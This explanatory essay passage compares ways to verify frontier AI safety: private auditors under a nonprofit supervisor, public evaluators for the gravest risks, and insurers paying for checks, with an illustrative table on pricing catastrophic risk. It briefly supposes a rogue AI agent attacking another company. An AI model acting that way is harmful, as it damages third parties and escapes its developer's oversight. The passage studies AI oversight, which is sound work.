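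The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. An audit's conclusions should expire when the facts behind them change, because a model may behave differently after an update. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, the paper recommends standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

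The supervisor would be a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. It would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the paper. They know the work well, but their organisations would also benefit from a market for it.

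Weil thinks that to supervise private auditors, the government would need the same expertise that it lacks and relies on them to provide. To tell a lenient verifier from a competent one, officials must be able to question verifiers' technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies. He argues that a government that could do this well would have much less need to outsource the checking. He compares the proposed verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could look for the agency that would give them the best rating.

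The proposal's defenders can answer that supervising auditors takes fewer experts than doing every audit. An authority with ten specialists could repeat parts of a few audits each year, and a nonprofit could pay those specialists more than a ministry can. Freedman and Hadfield add that steady demand for verification would draw expertise from developers to independent firms. Both answers are reasonable, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would change little if only four or five evaluators were qualified.

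### Public evaluators for the gravest risks

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) propose dividing auditing between public and private bodies according to risk. They compared nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. Public bodies were more involved where possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify.

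For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that look inside a model or use other non-public access to it. Private auditors, under public supervision, could examine a company's management and security or test a model from the outside, as a user would. A public body would not have developers as clients, so it would not lose business by reporting a danger. Public budgets and industry fees would pay for the system.

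This would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff. The AI Office has had trouble filling far fewer posts. A government can also decide for political reasons not to find out about a problem or not to act on one. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, so an American public evaluator might currently have little support from the president.

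Stein and colleagues answer the first worry by arguing that public bodies can build expertise by doing audits. They also think a public role suits an industry with few developers and few new models, because the number of audits stays manageable. But they describe how existing systems divide the work without comparing how well those systems perform, and they call their staffing figures rough. The political worry is harder to answer, though a law could give the evaluator a fixed budget and a duty to publish, which would at least make it harder to suppress a bad result quietly.

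An evaluator also needs someone to act on its findings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Almost every evaluation body in the study lacked the power to act on what it found. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

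In such a country, a public institute could find that a model helps users attack power stations and still be unable to stop the model's sale. It could tell the developer, publish a warning or persuade another agency to use powers it already has. Those options have some value, and developers may cooperate more readily with an institute that has no powers. But a developer that disagrees with a finding can ignore it. The study covers written rules as of July 2026, so it cannot show how often informal pressure works.

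### Insurers as paymasters

Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the checking. The insurer pays if a model causes harm that the policy covers, so it loses money by underestimating a risk. It could hire the same specialists an auditor would, or pay METR or Apollo to evaluate the model. It could also refuse to renew the policy until the developer fixes a problem.

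He cites Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing body that fire insurers backed in 1894 because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but he thinks the arrangement still works because customers want products that won't hurt them. An AI model may harm someone other than its customers, as when a rogue agent attacks another company, so its customers have less reason to demand careful tests.

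Insurers have little experience pricing such harm. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had a record of losses, and charged more when they were unsure. A developer could then lower its premium by giving evaluators better access.

Catastrophes are a harder problem, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer has $10 billion to pay claims and covers a developer that creates two risks:

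| Risk | Yearly chance | Harm | Expected harm | Insurer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cyberattack | 5% | $2 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million |

Although the catastrophe does ten times as much expected harm as the cyberattack, the insurer's expected loss from the cyberattack is ten times as large. An insurer concerned only with money would therefore have its inspectors spend more time on the cyberattack.

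Weil accepts this limit but replies that many precautions, such as securing models against theft and containing them during tests, reduce both kinds of risk. He would also make insurers disclose their assessments and pay for false ones, and make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes. He wants targeted public oversight for the risks that premiums don't reflect. His proposal was meant to reduce the need for government experts, but this oversight would again require them, although perhaps fewer.

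He also suggests that courts award punitive damages after near misses, in proportion to the harm a catastrophe would have caused. A developer would then have to pay for taking a grave risk while it still had the money. But a court would first need to know how close the catastrophe came to happening. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators had six days at OpenAI and needed its permission to be there.
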